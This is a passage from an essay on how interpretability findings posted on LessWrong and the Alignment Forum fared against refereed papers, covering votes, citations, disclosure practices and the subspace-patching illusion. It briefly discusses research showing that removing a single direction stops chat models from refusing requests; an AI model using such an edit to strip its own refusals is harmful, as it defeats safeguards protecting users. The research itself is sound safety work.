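Votes mostly measured interest. The LessWrong profile of Lisa Thiergart, a co-author, lists the GPT-2-XL post with 439 points and 98 comments, and *ActAdd*, the announcement of a full paper with "a few systematic tests" added, with 105 points and 3 comments. The first post on the maze work got 334 points, while the announcement of the preprint got 70 points and no comments. An April Fools' Day post about the team's theory got 170 points. Readers therefore gave most of their attention to the least tested version and said little about the experiments they might have asked for.

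This is partly because people don't vote twice for the same idea. Voters found the totals hard to interpret. One asked why the first glitch token post had the tenth most upvotes in the site's history, adjusted for the growth in votes.

Moderators curate a few posts a week, featuring them and emailing them to subscribers, usually with a comment explaining why. The moderator who curated the GPT-2-XL post called the mechanism interesting and promising, expressed a lot of uncertainty about its usefulness, and asked for more work in the area. The moderator did not claim that anyone had checked the results. Curation is a recommendation to read a post, so it can spread mistaken results as easily as correct ones.

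In the annual review, held each December, members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them, and vote on which should enter the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection. The delay lets reviewers take later findings into account. One reviewer of the glitch token post, for example, explained the mechanism in a few sentences, which nobody could have done with confidence when the post appeared. The reviewer also wrote that newer versions had mostly or entirely removed the problem. Land and Bartolo's tests showed that this was wrong if the reviewer meant language models in general.

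Authors may review their own posts, as Nanda did for the modular addition work. In an unusually frank review, he said he was proud of the work as proof that researchers could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but thought people overrated the algorithm itself and the explanation of grokking. A self-review like this can show how an author's views have changed, though it isn't an independent check. The review process also works only for posts that people still remember, so a serious error in an obscure post can escape it.

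### What refereeing added

Nanda's review also contains the most direct comparison of a forum post with refereed publication. The modular addition paper was his first serious experience of peer review, and ICLR gave it a spotlight, which only a minority of accepted papers receive. He thought the process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much clearer, and the work easier to cite and more respectable. But he found academic conventions tedious and irritating, and regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix.

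He thought that academic publication accounted for less than half of the work's benefit to the growth of the field, and that the work's popularity on Twitter had done much more to make people aware of it. He was unsure whether submitting it had been worthwhile. Submission took him less effort than it might have, because Lawrence Chan did almost all of it.

Nanda also gave much of the credit for the improvements to Chan's skill, so it is hard to say what the referees contributed. A capable co-author who expects hostile readers will rewrite a paper and rerun its experiments before any referee sees it. The extra training runs that Chan and Nanda added are the sort of evidence that conference referees expect but forum readers don't. The pressure to supply such evidence seems to be the main advantage of refereeing over comments. Hendrycks could only ask for an experiment, but a referee can recommend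 rejection if the authors refuse to run one.

The effect of refereeing on the steering paper is less clear, because Turner and colleagues don't say whether a referee prompted the standardised tests that helped to overturn their state-of-the-art claim.

Referees can also pass a reasonable but wrong argument. Those at ICLR accepted the Othello paper's claim that the board representation was nonlinear. They had little reason to object from reading the paper, and Nanda found the mistake only by running a new experiment. Anyone in a comment thread who has the code and a few hours can try something similar.

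Neither readers nor referees were likely to discover how well steering works across many models. An early hint appeared in the comments on the GPT-2-XL post, when someone asked about other models. A member of Turner's team answered that the method worked about as well on Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, but that GPT-J was harder to steer for some unknown reason, and the discussion moved on. Two years later, Da Silva and colleagues tested related methods on dozens of models and found that many showed no improvement and some got worse. A study of that size is a research project in its own right, far more than a commenter or referee would do for somebody else's paper.

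## How posts were cited and became papers

Seven of the findings described so far ended up in papers, though not always in papers by the people who had posted them.

| Finding | Post | First preprint | Interval | Where the paper appeared | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Aug 2022 | Jan 2023 | 5 months | ICLR 2023 | The post's two authors and three others |
| Refusal | Apr 2024 | June 2024 | 2 months | NeurIPS 2024 | The post's authors and two of its reviewers |
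| Othello | Mar 2023 | Sept 2023 | 5 months | BlackboxNLP 2023 | Nanda, Lee, and an author of the paper being revised |
| Sparse autoencoders | Dec 2022 | Sept 2023 | 9 months | ICLR 2024 | Another team, supervised by one of the post's authors |
| Glitch tokens | Feb 2023 | May 2024 | 15 months | EMNLP 2024 | Land and Bartolo, who had no part in the posts |
| Attribution patching | 2022 or 2023, on Nanda's website | Oct 2023 | Unclear | NeurIPS workshop 2023, BlackboxNLP 2024 | Syed, Rager and Conmy |
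| Activation addition | May 2023 | Aug 2023 | 3 months | No confirmed acceptance | The post's team and later additions |

The people who wrote the posts on modular addition and refusal also wrote the papers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) described a project that became a preprint five months later. Jacob Steinhardt, who complained that forum posts seldom cite earlier work, was a coauthor of the preprint. The refusal paper followed its post fastest because Arditi and colleagues had written the post as a preview.

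The Othello paper has a more unusual author list. Wattenberg had co-written the earlier paper whose interpretation Nanda's post revised, and he then joined Nanda and Lee in publishing the revision. Having an original author co-sign the published correction is an unusually clear way to settle a disagreement.

Researchers unconnected to the original posts on glitch tokens later wrote the finding up in papers. That gave it its most independent test, but for more than a year anyone who wanted to cite it had little besides the posts. Syed, Rager and Conmy also wrote up a method they had not invented, attribution patching. They were not entirely unconnected to its earlier work, since Syed later co-wrote the refusal paper with Nanda, who had already described the method.

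Activation addition spread as a preprint, and the lack of a conference acceptance doesn't seem to have held it back much. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, cites it as a standard example of steering vectors, next to a 2022 paper by Subramani and others. Waiting for acceptance would have been slow, since even the quickest papers in the table took about eight months to get from post to conference.

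### arXiv and the question of who was first

arXiv rejected the grokking paper twice before posting it in January 2023. arXiv's moderators check topic and form, not results, so the rejections are little evidence about the quality of the work. They do show that researchers can't count on arXiv accepting work they first posted on a forum.

Staying off arXiv caused confusion too. A DeepMind reading group that discussed the steering post was puzzled that it wasn't there.

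arXiv also matters for priority. In the argument over the steering post's references, Hendrycks defended what he called the usual standard, which dates an idea from the first appearance of a standard-length paper on arXiv. Otherwise, he said, people would rush out snippets before doing careful work. Another commenter had pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion were adding and subtracting model weights about two months before the task-vector paper came out. By Hendrycks's standard, that doesn't count.

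By the same standard, activation addition would date from August 2023 instead of May, and some of the field's common tools would have no date. The standard may be a sensible way to reward careful work, but it is a poor way to record who had an idea first, because a dated public post is better evidence of that.

### Posts that papers cite directly

Refereed papers cite informal work, sometimes to disagree with it. The January 2023 preprint on modular addition cites a 2022 blog post by Beren Millidge, which suggested that training moves randomly among solutions, and presents evidence against that idea. Later papers used three other pieces of forum research.

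The oldest is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A transformer normally turns only its final vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same last steps, rescaling and unembedding, to the residual stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding table, and $p_\ell$ is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Suppose the unembedding scores " cat" by the first number in the stream and " dog" by the second. If the stream is (2, 1) after one layer and a later layer adds (0, 3), the lens's top prediction changes from " cat" to " dog".

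In the largest GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that middle layers often already gave a reasonable prediction, which later layers refined. After "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, while the correct word was "billion". The model also seemed to discard its input almost immediately, since the first layer's output looked much more like the final prediction than like the current token. Two readers suggested also measuring the distance from the input. That made the change look much smaller, and nostalgebraist added the new plots to the post. Some rare words, such as "plasma", were quite well preserved.

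The post explains that the trick could fail if a network did the same computation but rotated its vectors at every layer, because the final unembedding could not decode the earlier ones. Something like this does happen. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, and that different layers can represent the same feature differently. It addresses this by training a small correction for each layer. nostalgebraist had already noted in May 2021 that a modified decoder helped dramatically with some models.

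Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the logit lens as widely used, but cite several critics who consider it a largely incomplete causal explanation. Like a probe, it shows what information someone can read from a layer, but not how the model uses that information. In a teaching chapter, the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, credits "an anonymous blog post" with the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model.

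*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum sequence from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test for explanations of neural networks. The test treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim that certain activations can be swapped for others without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose the hypothesis is that an attention head in a bracket-checking model registers only whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The strings "(())" and "))((" both do, so replacing the head's activation on one with its activation on the other should make no difference. If many such swaps leave the model's performance intact, the explanation passes the test. If performance drops, the head must carry other information that the model uses.

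*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, sets out the same method as a paper. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) cite Chan's team for the point that, in activation patching, setting an activation to zero or to its average takes the model too far from anything it normally computes. Conmy and colleagues swapped in activations from other inputs, on the grounds that more interpretability projects had done it that way. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Geiger and colleagues include causal scrubbing, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering among the methods they bring under one mathematical theory of causal explanation.

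The docstring circuit, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak published as a post in 2023, had a different afterlife. They studied a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. It reads a Python function whose arguments are, say, `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, followed by documentation that has covered `load` and `size`, and should predict `files` next. The circuit has three parts:

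- In the function's definition, heads in two successive layers pass information about `size` along to the position of `files`, so that this position carries a record of what came before it.
- In the documentation, an induction head finds that `size` was the last argument covered.
- In the final layer, two heads use both pieces of information to find `files` and copy it to the output.

The model chose the right argument about 75% of the time. It did so 56% of the time on a harder version, where extra arguments ruled out shortcuts such as counting lines. Heimersheim and Janiak warned that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance and that they left several leads unexplored.

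Conmy and colleagues then used it as one of five known circuits for testing ACDC, their automatic method. They treated each connection as either in the circuit or not, and scored ACDC by how well it separated the two. An incomplete circuit makes this score less reliable, because ACDC can be marked wrong for finding a connection that the circuit should have included. Conmy and colleagues call their measures imperfect and also used other tests, but a reader who sees only the benchmark score could easily miss the warning in the original post.

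Some of these citations also came from a small group of connected researchers. Heimersheim co-wrote the ACDC paper, as did Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on causal scrubbing. Conmy then used the docstring task again with Syed and colleagues. Reusing one's own test case isn't improper, but it is weaker evidence of wide adoption than the same number of citations from unconnected groups.

### What citation counts miss

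Citation counts for individual posts are scarce. MATS, where Rumbelow and Watkins did their work, lists *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, the first glitch token post, with 18 citations, but gives no source or date for the number. That count looks low for a post that started a line of research on automatic detection. MATS lists Rumbelow as Jessica Cooper, and databases can also fail to connect an author's work after a name change.

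Peer review probably doesn't explain the difference. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) stayed a preprint, yet a commenter on the co-authorship study *What holds AI safety together?* estimated that it had about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar. It is on arXiv, where databases can index it. It is also much broader in scope than a post about odd tokens, so the comparison is only suggestive.

LessWrong separately records links between its own pages, which databases that cover only papers do not count. More than 60 later posts and comments link to the logit lens post, the first from September 2020 and the latest from July 2026.

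Searches that follow citations can miss posts, because a post can link to a dozen papers without having a reference list that the search can use. To build the database for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the author started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety. The author acknowledges that work without an arXiv version is therefore underrepresented among the nearly 4,000 papers in the database, and has been looking for a better way to add posts.

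Citations also split among versions of the same work. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team, commenting on the project, said that the arXiv copies of some of the team's papers had close to zero citations, presumably because people cite the web pages. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite one Anthropic paper on superposition as an arXiv preprint and the dictionary-learning paper by Bricken and colleagues as a blog post. For the logit lens, they cite the original post and two later papers.

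A successful post can also lose citations to a later paper version. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* now has a note near the top linking to a significantly updated version on arXiv. If readers follow the link and cite that version instead, their citations don't show that they found the work through the post.

### Studies of the literature

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure forum research alongside arXiv. Its dataset includes 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers on alignment, as well as books, newsletters, interview transcripts and other material. Output on the two platforms grew from under 20 articles in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Forum posts usually had one author and almost always fewer than five, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60. Part of this gap arose because the forum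 didn't let all users add co-authors until 2019.

To identify topics, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a vector, then sorted the vectors into five clusters. Conceptual work on the foundations of alignment, human values and governance tended to be on the forum, while applied work on training agents and on systems such as language models tended to be on arXiv. The modular addition post came two months after this study. It described an experimental project with trained networks and a notebook of code, which would more likely have gone to arXiv under this pattern, so the interpretability posts were probably unusual for the forum when they started.

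The collection initially showed a false, sharp decline in arXiv papers after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed newer papers, since they had built on a list from 2020. They trained a classifier on the papers they had, applied it to arXiv's AI section, and added 4,621 more. The decline disappeared, and arXiv papers grew as fast as forum posts. The additions probably include a fair amount of other AI research, because the classifier would rank a random alignment paper above a random paper from the alignment papers' reference lists only about 75% of the time.

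"What holds AI safety together?", by two doctoral students in social science, covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors. The students picked the papers by hand, partly from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and expert reading lists. In their network, a paper with $n$ authors adds a link of weight $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ between each pair, which is 1 for two co-authors and 0.5 for each pair in a team of five. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the others.

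Readers objected that 200 papers was too few, and one noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. Readers also suggested citation analysis. The students had considered it but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for the age of each work in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. Citations were also hard to interpret, since people cite work they reject as well as work they build on. So neither study measures how often papers cite posts, and the best evidence on that is still individual cases like the three above.

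### Two communities studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the missing citations to the separate histories of two research groups. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and ACL, the main NLP conference, added a track on the subject in 2020. Mechanistic interpretability started separately in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the important pixels in an image. Around 2021, the mechanistic interpretability group moved to language models without engaging with the NLP researchers.

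Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums including LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. NLP researchers who didn't read the forums had no way of knowing what was posted there. The dates in the table fit this account well, since only the modular addition preprint came out before mid-2023.

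When the two groups did interact, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper as important but regretted that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Hendrycks, who co-wrote that paper, had made much the same complaint about Turner's post in the same year, which suggests that the problem wasn't limited to forum posts.

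Some of the complaints are easy to check. Nanda's popular guide traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers had also been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018. Reading lists in mechanistic interpretability tutorials often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could learn the field without encountering this earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the clash with selected social media posts, which show that some people were frustrated but not how many.

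According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later survey, defenders of the mechanistic approach replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. That may justify the work, but it isn't a reason to leave out earlier methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe also doubt that the difference in method was large. They see the goals and techniques of the new language-model work as a direct continuation of what NLP researchers were already doing, and note that gradient-based attribution, which Olah's term was meant to exclude, has returned as attribution patching. But they credit the newcomers with advances, such as explaining how pairs of attention heads work together in induction, and with much of the field's recent growth.

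At a 2023 BlackboxNLP panel on the divide, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers were submitting more to general machine-learning conferences but not to specialised NLP venues. One deterrent had been ACL's preprint policy, which ACL has since dropped. The policy would have mattered especially to people who liked to publish early.

Saphra and Wiegreffe slightly overstate this point when they say the effort had not reached those venues. Nanda's own Othello paper appeared in the proceedings of that same 2023 workshop, which Belinkov helped edit. The attribution patching paper by Syed and colleagues appeared in the 2024 proceedings, as did Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the divide.

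## What the posts disclosed and what they left out

NLP researchers complained mostly that mechanistic interpretability researchers failed to cite earlier work, but citations are only one thing to look for in an experimental report. The tables compare seven of the original write-ups on eight points, including held-out checks, which are tests on data or settings not used to develop the method. The glitch token row covers the first two posts together, and the attribution patching write-up appeared on Nanda's website rather than on a forum.

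| Post | Models | Main measurements | Baselines | Held-out checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | ChatGPT, GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J | Share of tokens copied | English words, random strings | None |
| Modular addition | One network in detail, others on three more tasks | Loss, variance explained | The unedited network | 70% of the number pairs |
| Steering | GPT-2-XL | Perplexity, counts of wedding words | No steering, random vectors, an extra word | Examples repeated with new settings |
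| Othello | One network | Probe accuracy, individual edits | Published error rates of earlier probes | Probe for one player's turns tried on the other's |
| Sparse autoencoders | Artificial data, one language model | Similarity between feature directions | Another kind of autoencoder, on artificial data | None |
| Attribution patching | GPT-2 small | Agreement with real patches | Activation patching | None |
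| Refusal | Chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Refusal and safety scores | The unedited models | Direction chosen on one set of requests, tested on another |

| Post | Code | Failures reported | Confidence stated | Earlier work discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Prompt-search code, saved completions | Centroid idea failed in GPT-2 XL | Partial explanation, work in progress | Almost none at first |
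| Modular addition | Notebook | Unexplained neurons and a late drop in loss | Labels on the main sections | Other accounts of grokking |
| Steering | Notebooks | A section on vectors that didn't work | Very uncertain how useful it would be | Appendix covering about 14 works |
| Othello | Notebook and training code | Some edits weak or in need of tuning | Label at the top | The paper it revised, at length |
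| Sparse autoencoders | None | Language model results unlike the artificial ones | Preliminary and incomplete | Older research on sparse coding |
| Attribution patching | Notebook | Bad estimates for the residual stream and first MLP | Incomplete, for generating hypotheses | Other kinds of patching |
| Refusal | Notebook | Circuit analysis gave little insight | No claim about what the direction represents | Section added after comments |

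The posts did much better on the items in the second table than on those in the first. Sharing a notebook, admitting a failure or saying how sure you are takes a few hours, while testing ten models or setting up a rival method can take weeks. People who wanted to publish quickly did the quick tasks well and often skipped the slow ones. The refusal post did best on the slow tasks, probably because Arditi and colleagues were already preparing a conference paper.

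Conjecture was the only team that released no code, saying it wanted to avoid the extra work of preparing code for an interim result. That left the work to people who wanted to replicate its experiment on artificial data. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reports at least three such replications by June 2023. Its own replication was done with help from Sharkey and borrowed some of the code for generating the data.

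### Labels and selection rules

In the modular addition post, Nanda put each caveat beside the claim it concerned, whereas conference papers usually gather them in a limitations section near the end. He was confident in the experiments on phase changes but less confident that the results would extend beyond toy tasks. He called his explanation of grokking fairly speculative and warned that it "could easily be totally wrong". He was "pretty confident" that he had fully reverse-engineered the network, but called his account of how the algorithm developed during training "shakier".

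These labels were useful, and the ICLR paper mostly supported them, though "fully" was too strong given the neurons he couldn't explain. A footnote also disclosed a flaw in excluded loss, one of his measures of progress. It was meant to concern only the training data, but he had fitted the strength of the waves using all the number pairs, so it depended slightly on the test pairs too. He thought fitting to the training pairs alone would probably also work.

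Caveats help only if readers remember them. Conjecture's team told readers to take one plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt", but people still read too much into its estimate of 100,000 features. In his later comment, however, Sharkey defended Conjecture's then-policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which had drawn criticism he thought undeserved. Two teams had gone on to use the method in parallel, which he considered a partial vindication. This is some evidence for the policy, but a fair assessment would also count the quick reports that produced nothing useful or misled people.

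The steering post had an unusually explicit rule for choosing examples. Turner's team fixed the random seed and the sampling settings, then showed the best of three completions for each example. For the comparison at the top of the post, it chose the best of 30, explaining that it wanted a striking change of mood without swearing. The full results were in the notebook. If a single completion is good with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ is good is

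$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a vector works only 10% of the time, the best of three tries will look good 27% of the time, and the best of 30 will look good 96% of the time. The opening example is therefore very weak evidence of how often the method works, and the policy lets readers see this.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* labelled its examples of harmful answers "cherry-picked" and relied on scores for its main claim. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda wrote that his edits were the first few he had tried. Rumbelow and Watkins stated no rule for choosing examples, but they shared their records for the first 73 glitch tokens so that others could try to reproduce the strangest replies. They also disclosed that they had rarely generated more than 15 answers to the same prompt, even though the answers varied.

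### Puzzles, diaries and open questions

The posts also included results that nobody fully understood. Turner gave a 75% chance that adding only some of the 1,600 numbers in the wedding vector would fail, since removing half of a vector's numbers usually changes its direction considerably. Instead, the wedding content in the completions rose fairly smoothly as the team added more of the vector. For one prompt, the first 1,120 numbers produced more wedding words than all 1,600 did. The team offered an explanation for the gradual rise but said that it didn't account for the peak. A commenter suggested that the full vector might overshoot, and proposed varying its strength and the fraction added at the same time.

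A conference paper would probably have left this out because it supports no particular claim. It was useful in the post, both as a warning that the team didn't know why its method worked and as an easy experiment for others to try.

The research diary in Nanda's Othello post lets readers judge how much searching led to the final result, which is hard to tell from a finished paper. He also listed questions he hadn't answered, including how a transformer could work out every board position in parallel. A group he supervised later studied that question and found the many local rules. At the end of the modular addition post, he suggested that newcomers start by training a network to subtract, working out what algorithm it should use, and seeing whether the same analysis finds it.

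Publishing a list like this gives away ideas the author might have used later. Nanda had a practical reason to do it anyway, since he was looking for an assistant and invited interested readers to contact him.

### What was missing

Five of the seven write-ups relied on a single trained network or language model for their main evidence. This was reasonable for modular addition, where the aim was to show that reverse-engineering was possible at all. It was riskier for steering, which the team presented as a way to control language models in general. In the steering post's acknowledgements, the team thanks Garrett Baker for running tests on GPT-J and says the post doesn't include them. Readers could learn only from the comments that GPT-J was harder to steer. The team may have had an innocent reason for leaving the tests out, such as their being unfinished, but readers would have learned more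 about how widely the method works from one sentence about them than from another successful example.

Most of the posts had baselines, but limited ones. Comparing an edited model with an unedited one, or a steering vector with a random one, shows whether an intervention does anything specific, but not whether it works better than existing methods. The steering post compared its method with no other way to control the model except a deliberately crude prompt, and steering later did badly against competing methods. Attribution patching did much better on this point because it had an obvious comparison in the slower method it approximated. The refusal post lacked even a simple specificity control, deleting a random direction, although few readers would have expected that to stop a model from refusing.

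The first glitch token post introduced its prompt search as a new interpretability method. One reader pointed to a 2019 paper on universal adversarial triggers, which had also searched for inputs that make a language model produce chosen output, and another linked to an earlier forum post exploring GPT-2's embeddings. A third recognised a known effect called hubness, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space are near neighbours of a great many others. The same effect had puzzled music retrieval researchers when a Joni Mitchell album kept appearing in their results. Rumbelow and Watkins credited a commenter with the hubness explanation in their next post. Hubness explains why the same tokens kept appearing near the centres of clusters, but not why a model can't repeat them.

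Turner's team cited its closest predecessor, a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues that steered a smaller GPT-2 with vectors found by optimisation. The team described those results in the appendix as "highly similar to ours in many ways", but in the conclusion it called activation additions "a brand new way to interact with language models". Elsewhere in the post, the team made a narrower claim about steering without optimisation, which anyone who read only the summary and conclusion could miss.

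The refusal team made a similar omission but fixed it quickly. On 28 April 2024, after a discussion in the comments, the team added a related-work section that separated its contribution from what was already known.

### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised the field's standards of evidence in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts from February 2023. He argued that researchers too often judged an explanation by whether it seemed right to them, relied on favourable examples, and studied toy problems without producing tools that an engineer would want. In his view, a good explanation should let someone predict how a network will handle new inputs, change its behaviour through a guided edit, or replace the network with something simpler that does the same job.

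By that standard, several of the posts did fairly well. Nanda replaced the modular addition network's scores with five cosines and got a lower loss. The refusal direction let researchers make a guided edit in many models. The work on glitch tokens eventually led to predictions, when Land and Bartolo used a model's weights to identify tokens that were likely to fail. The interim report on sparse autoencoders did none of these things for a language model, although it did not present the work as finished.

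Casper also challenged researchers to study two small networks, an image classifier and a transformer, and work out the secret labelling rule each had been trained to follow. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn posted solutions to both in May 2023. Their solutions were a good reply to doubts about whether the methods could discover anything their users didn't already know, but did little to address the complaint about toy problems because both networks were toy models.

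Nanda addressed that complaint in the Othello post, published a month after Casper's series. He wrote that small algorithmic models have clean circuits and known answers, but that it is easy to get absorbed in one that has nothing to do with language models. His example was his own work on grokking, which he had enjoyed but now thought was not very relevant to language models. He saw two ways to avoid this problem. One is to start with a specific question about language models and choose a toy model that is a good stand-in for it. The other is to study a toy model that resembles language models in general and hope that the lessons carry over.

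Othello-GPT was a bet on the second. It is a transformer that predicts the next token and has to keep track of a complicated state. But Othello has 60 moves, rigid rules and an exact solution, and Nanda listed these as reasons not to extrapolate too confidently. He was also less worried about scaling than many critics were. He thought people could probably find ways to speed up a method that worked but took a lot of labour, so the bigger danger was never getting really good at understanding even a four-layer model.

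That is a reasonable case for studying toy models, but it doesn't answer Casper's demand for useful tools. Researchers have since built tests closer to what Casper wanted, including circuit-discovery benchmarks, AxBench for steering, and DeepMind's trial of sparse autoencoders on harmful requests. Simpler methods performed best in the last two.

### Did refereed papers do better?

The fairest comparisons are between a post and the paper that grew out of it. For modular addition, Othello and refusal, the paper had more networks, larger samples or more thorough controls than the post. But the authors had also spent several more months on the work, so the format can't account for all of the difference.

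Refereed papers that didn't begin as posts went further than the posts in some ways but also had weaknesses. The original Othello paper by Li and colleagues had controls that Nanda's post lacked, including an untrained network and 2,000 systematic edits. Li and colleagues still tested only one architecture and drew the wrong conclusion when their linear probes failed. Huben and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoder features pinpointed what a model used for a task more precisely than other methods did, a kind of comparison missing from the interim report. But they used case studies of a few features to show that each had a single meaning and predictable effects on the output.

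Narrow test conditions were just as common in refereed work. In his attribution patching write-up, Nanda wrote that an explanation can be incomplete, leaving out part of how a component does its job, or too specific, covering only what the component does on one kind of text. He thought that nearly all circuit research on transformers leaned towards the specific, and he wasn't sure whether that was good or bad. But he called the ICLR paper on the names circuit in GPT-2 small too specific, because its authors studied the attention heads only on simple sentences of the kind they had chosen. The heads could be doing something else entirely on other text. Patching encourages such narrow testing because it works best on two nearly identical prompts.

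A missing control can also affect a whole line of research. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoder scores were broadly similar for trained and randomly initialized transformers.

Overall, conference papers were better than the posts at counting and comparing things, but not much better at testing many models or interpreting results. Those last two weaknesses seem common across the field. Overstated novelty and too little discussion of earlier work seem more closely tied to the forums, where an author could publish first and let readers supply the references.

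### When a successful edit misleads

Forum researchers also raised one of the field's standards. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda posted an early version of their argument on LessWrong in August 2023. The paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, followed in November and appeared at ICLR 2024. It concerns a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation lying along a chosen direction, or within a subspace spanned by a few directions. Makelov and colleagues showed that the output can change as expected even when the model does not store the relevant property in that direction.

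Their simplest example is a network with three neurons. For an input $x$, the activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$2h_2 + h_3,$$

where $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the second and third activations. The output always equals $x$, and the third neuron does all the work. The first neuron also holds $x$, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Now we patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. If the current input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with an input of 5, the activations in the two runs are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the coordinate along $v$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the first set, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

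The patch appears to work perfectly, yet it leaves the third neuron alone. It takes information from a neuron that the output ignores and uses it to switch on a neuron that normally does nothing. Patching the neurons one at a time reveals the problem:

| Patched part | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
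| Direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Deleting the direction doesn't expose the illusion either. Removing the coordinate along $v$ from $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0. So in this network a misleading direction can pass both the sufficiency and necessity tests that Arditi and colleagues later applied to refusal.

How much this matters depends on where researchers make the edit. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on anything later. Many directions like the first neuron's can therefore exist there. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP on the names task. Patching it changed the model's answers, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part that doesn't affect the rest of the network. They found the same problem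 in factual recall. The refusal edits were in the residual stream, which many later components read, so an illusion is less likely there, though the two tests alone don't rule it out.

Makelov and colleagues included a successful case of subspace patching on the names task, where earlier work on the circuit had already shown where to look. They didn't conclude that researchers should stop patching subspaces, but asked for this sort of additional evidence whenever someone claims to have found the direction a model uses.

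Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disagreed with Makelov and colleagues in a January 2024 preprint, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger had helped develop distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues had called into question, which trains a subspace to have the desired effect when patched. Wu and colleagues showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces, but wrote that the examples and discussion had moved the field forward.

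The reply is a good reason not to treat the definition as a pass-or-fail test, but it doesn't restore the old standard, under which a successful edit was enough. Anyone who can see all the activations in the three-neuron network will notice that the second neuron never varies until somebody edits it, whereas finding out whether something similar is happening in a language model takes a separate experiment.
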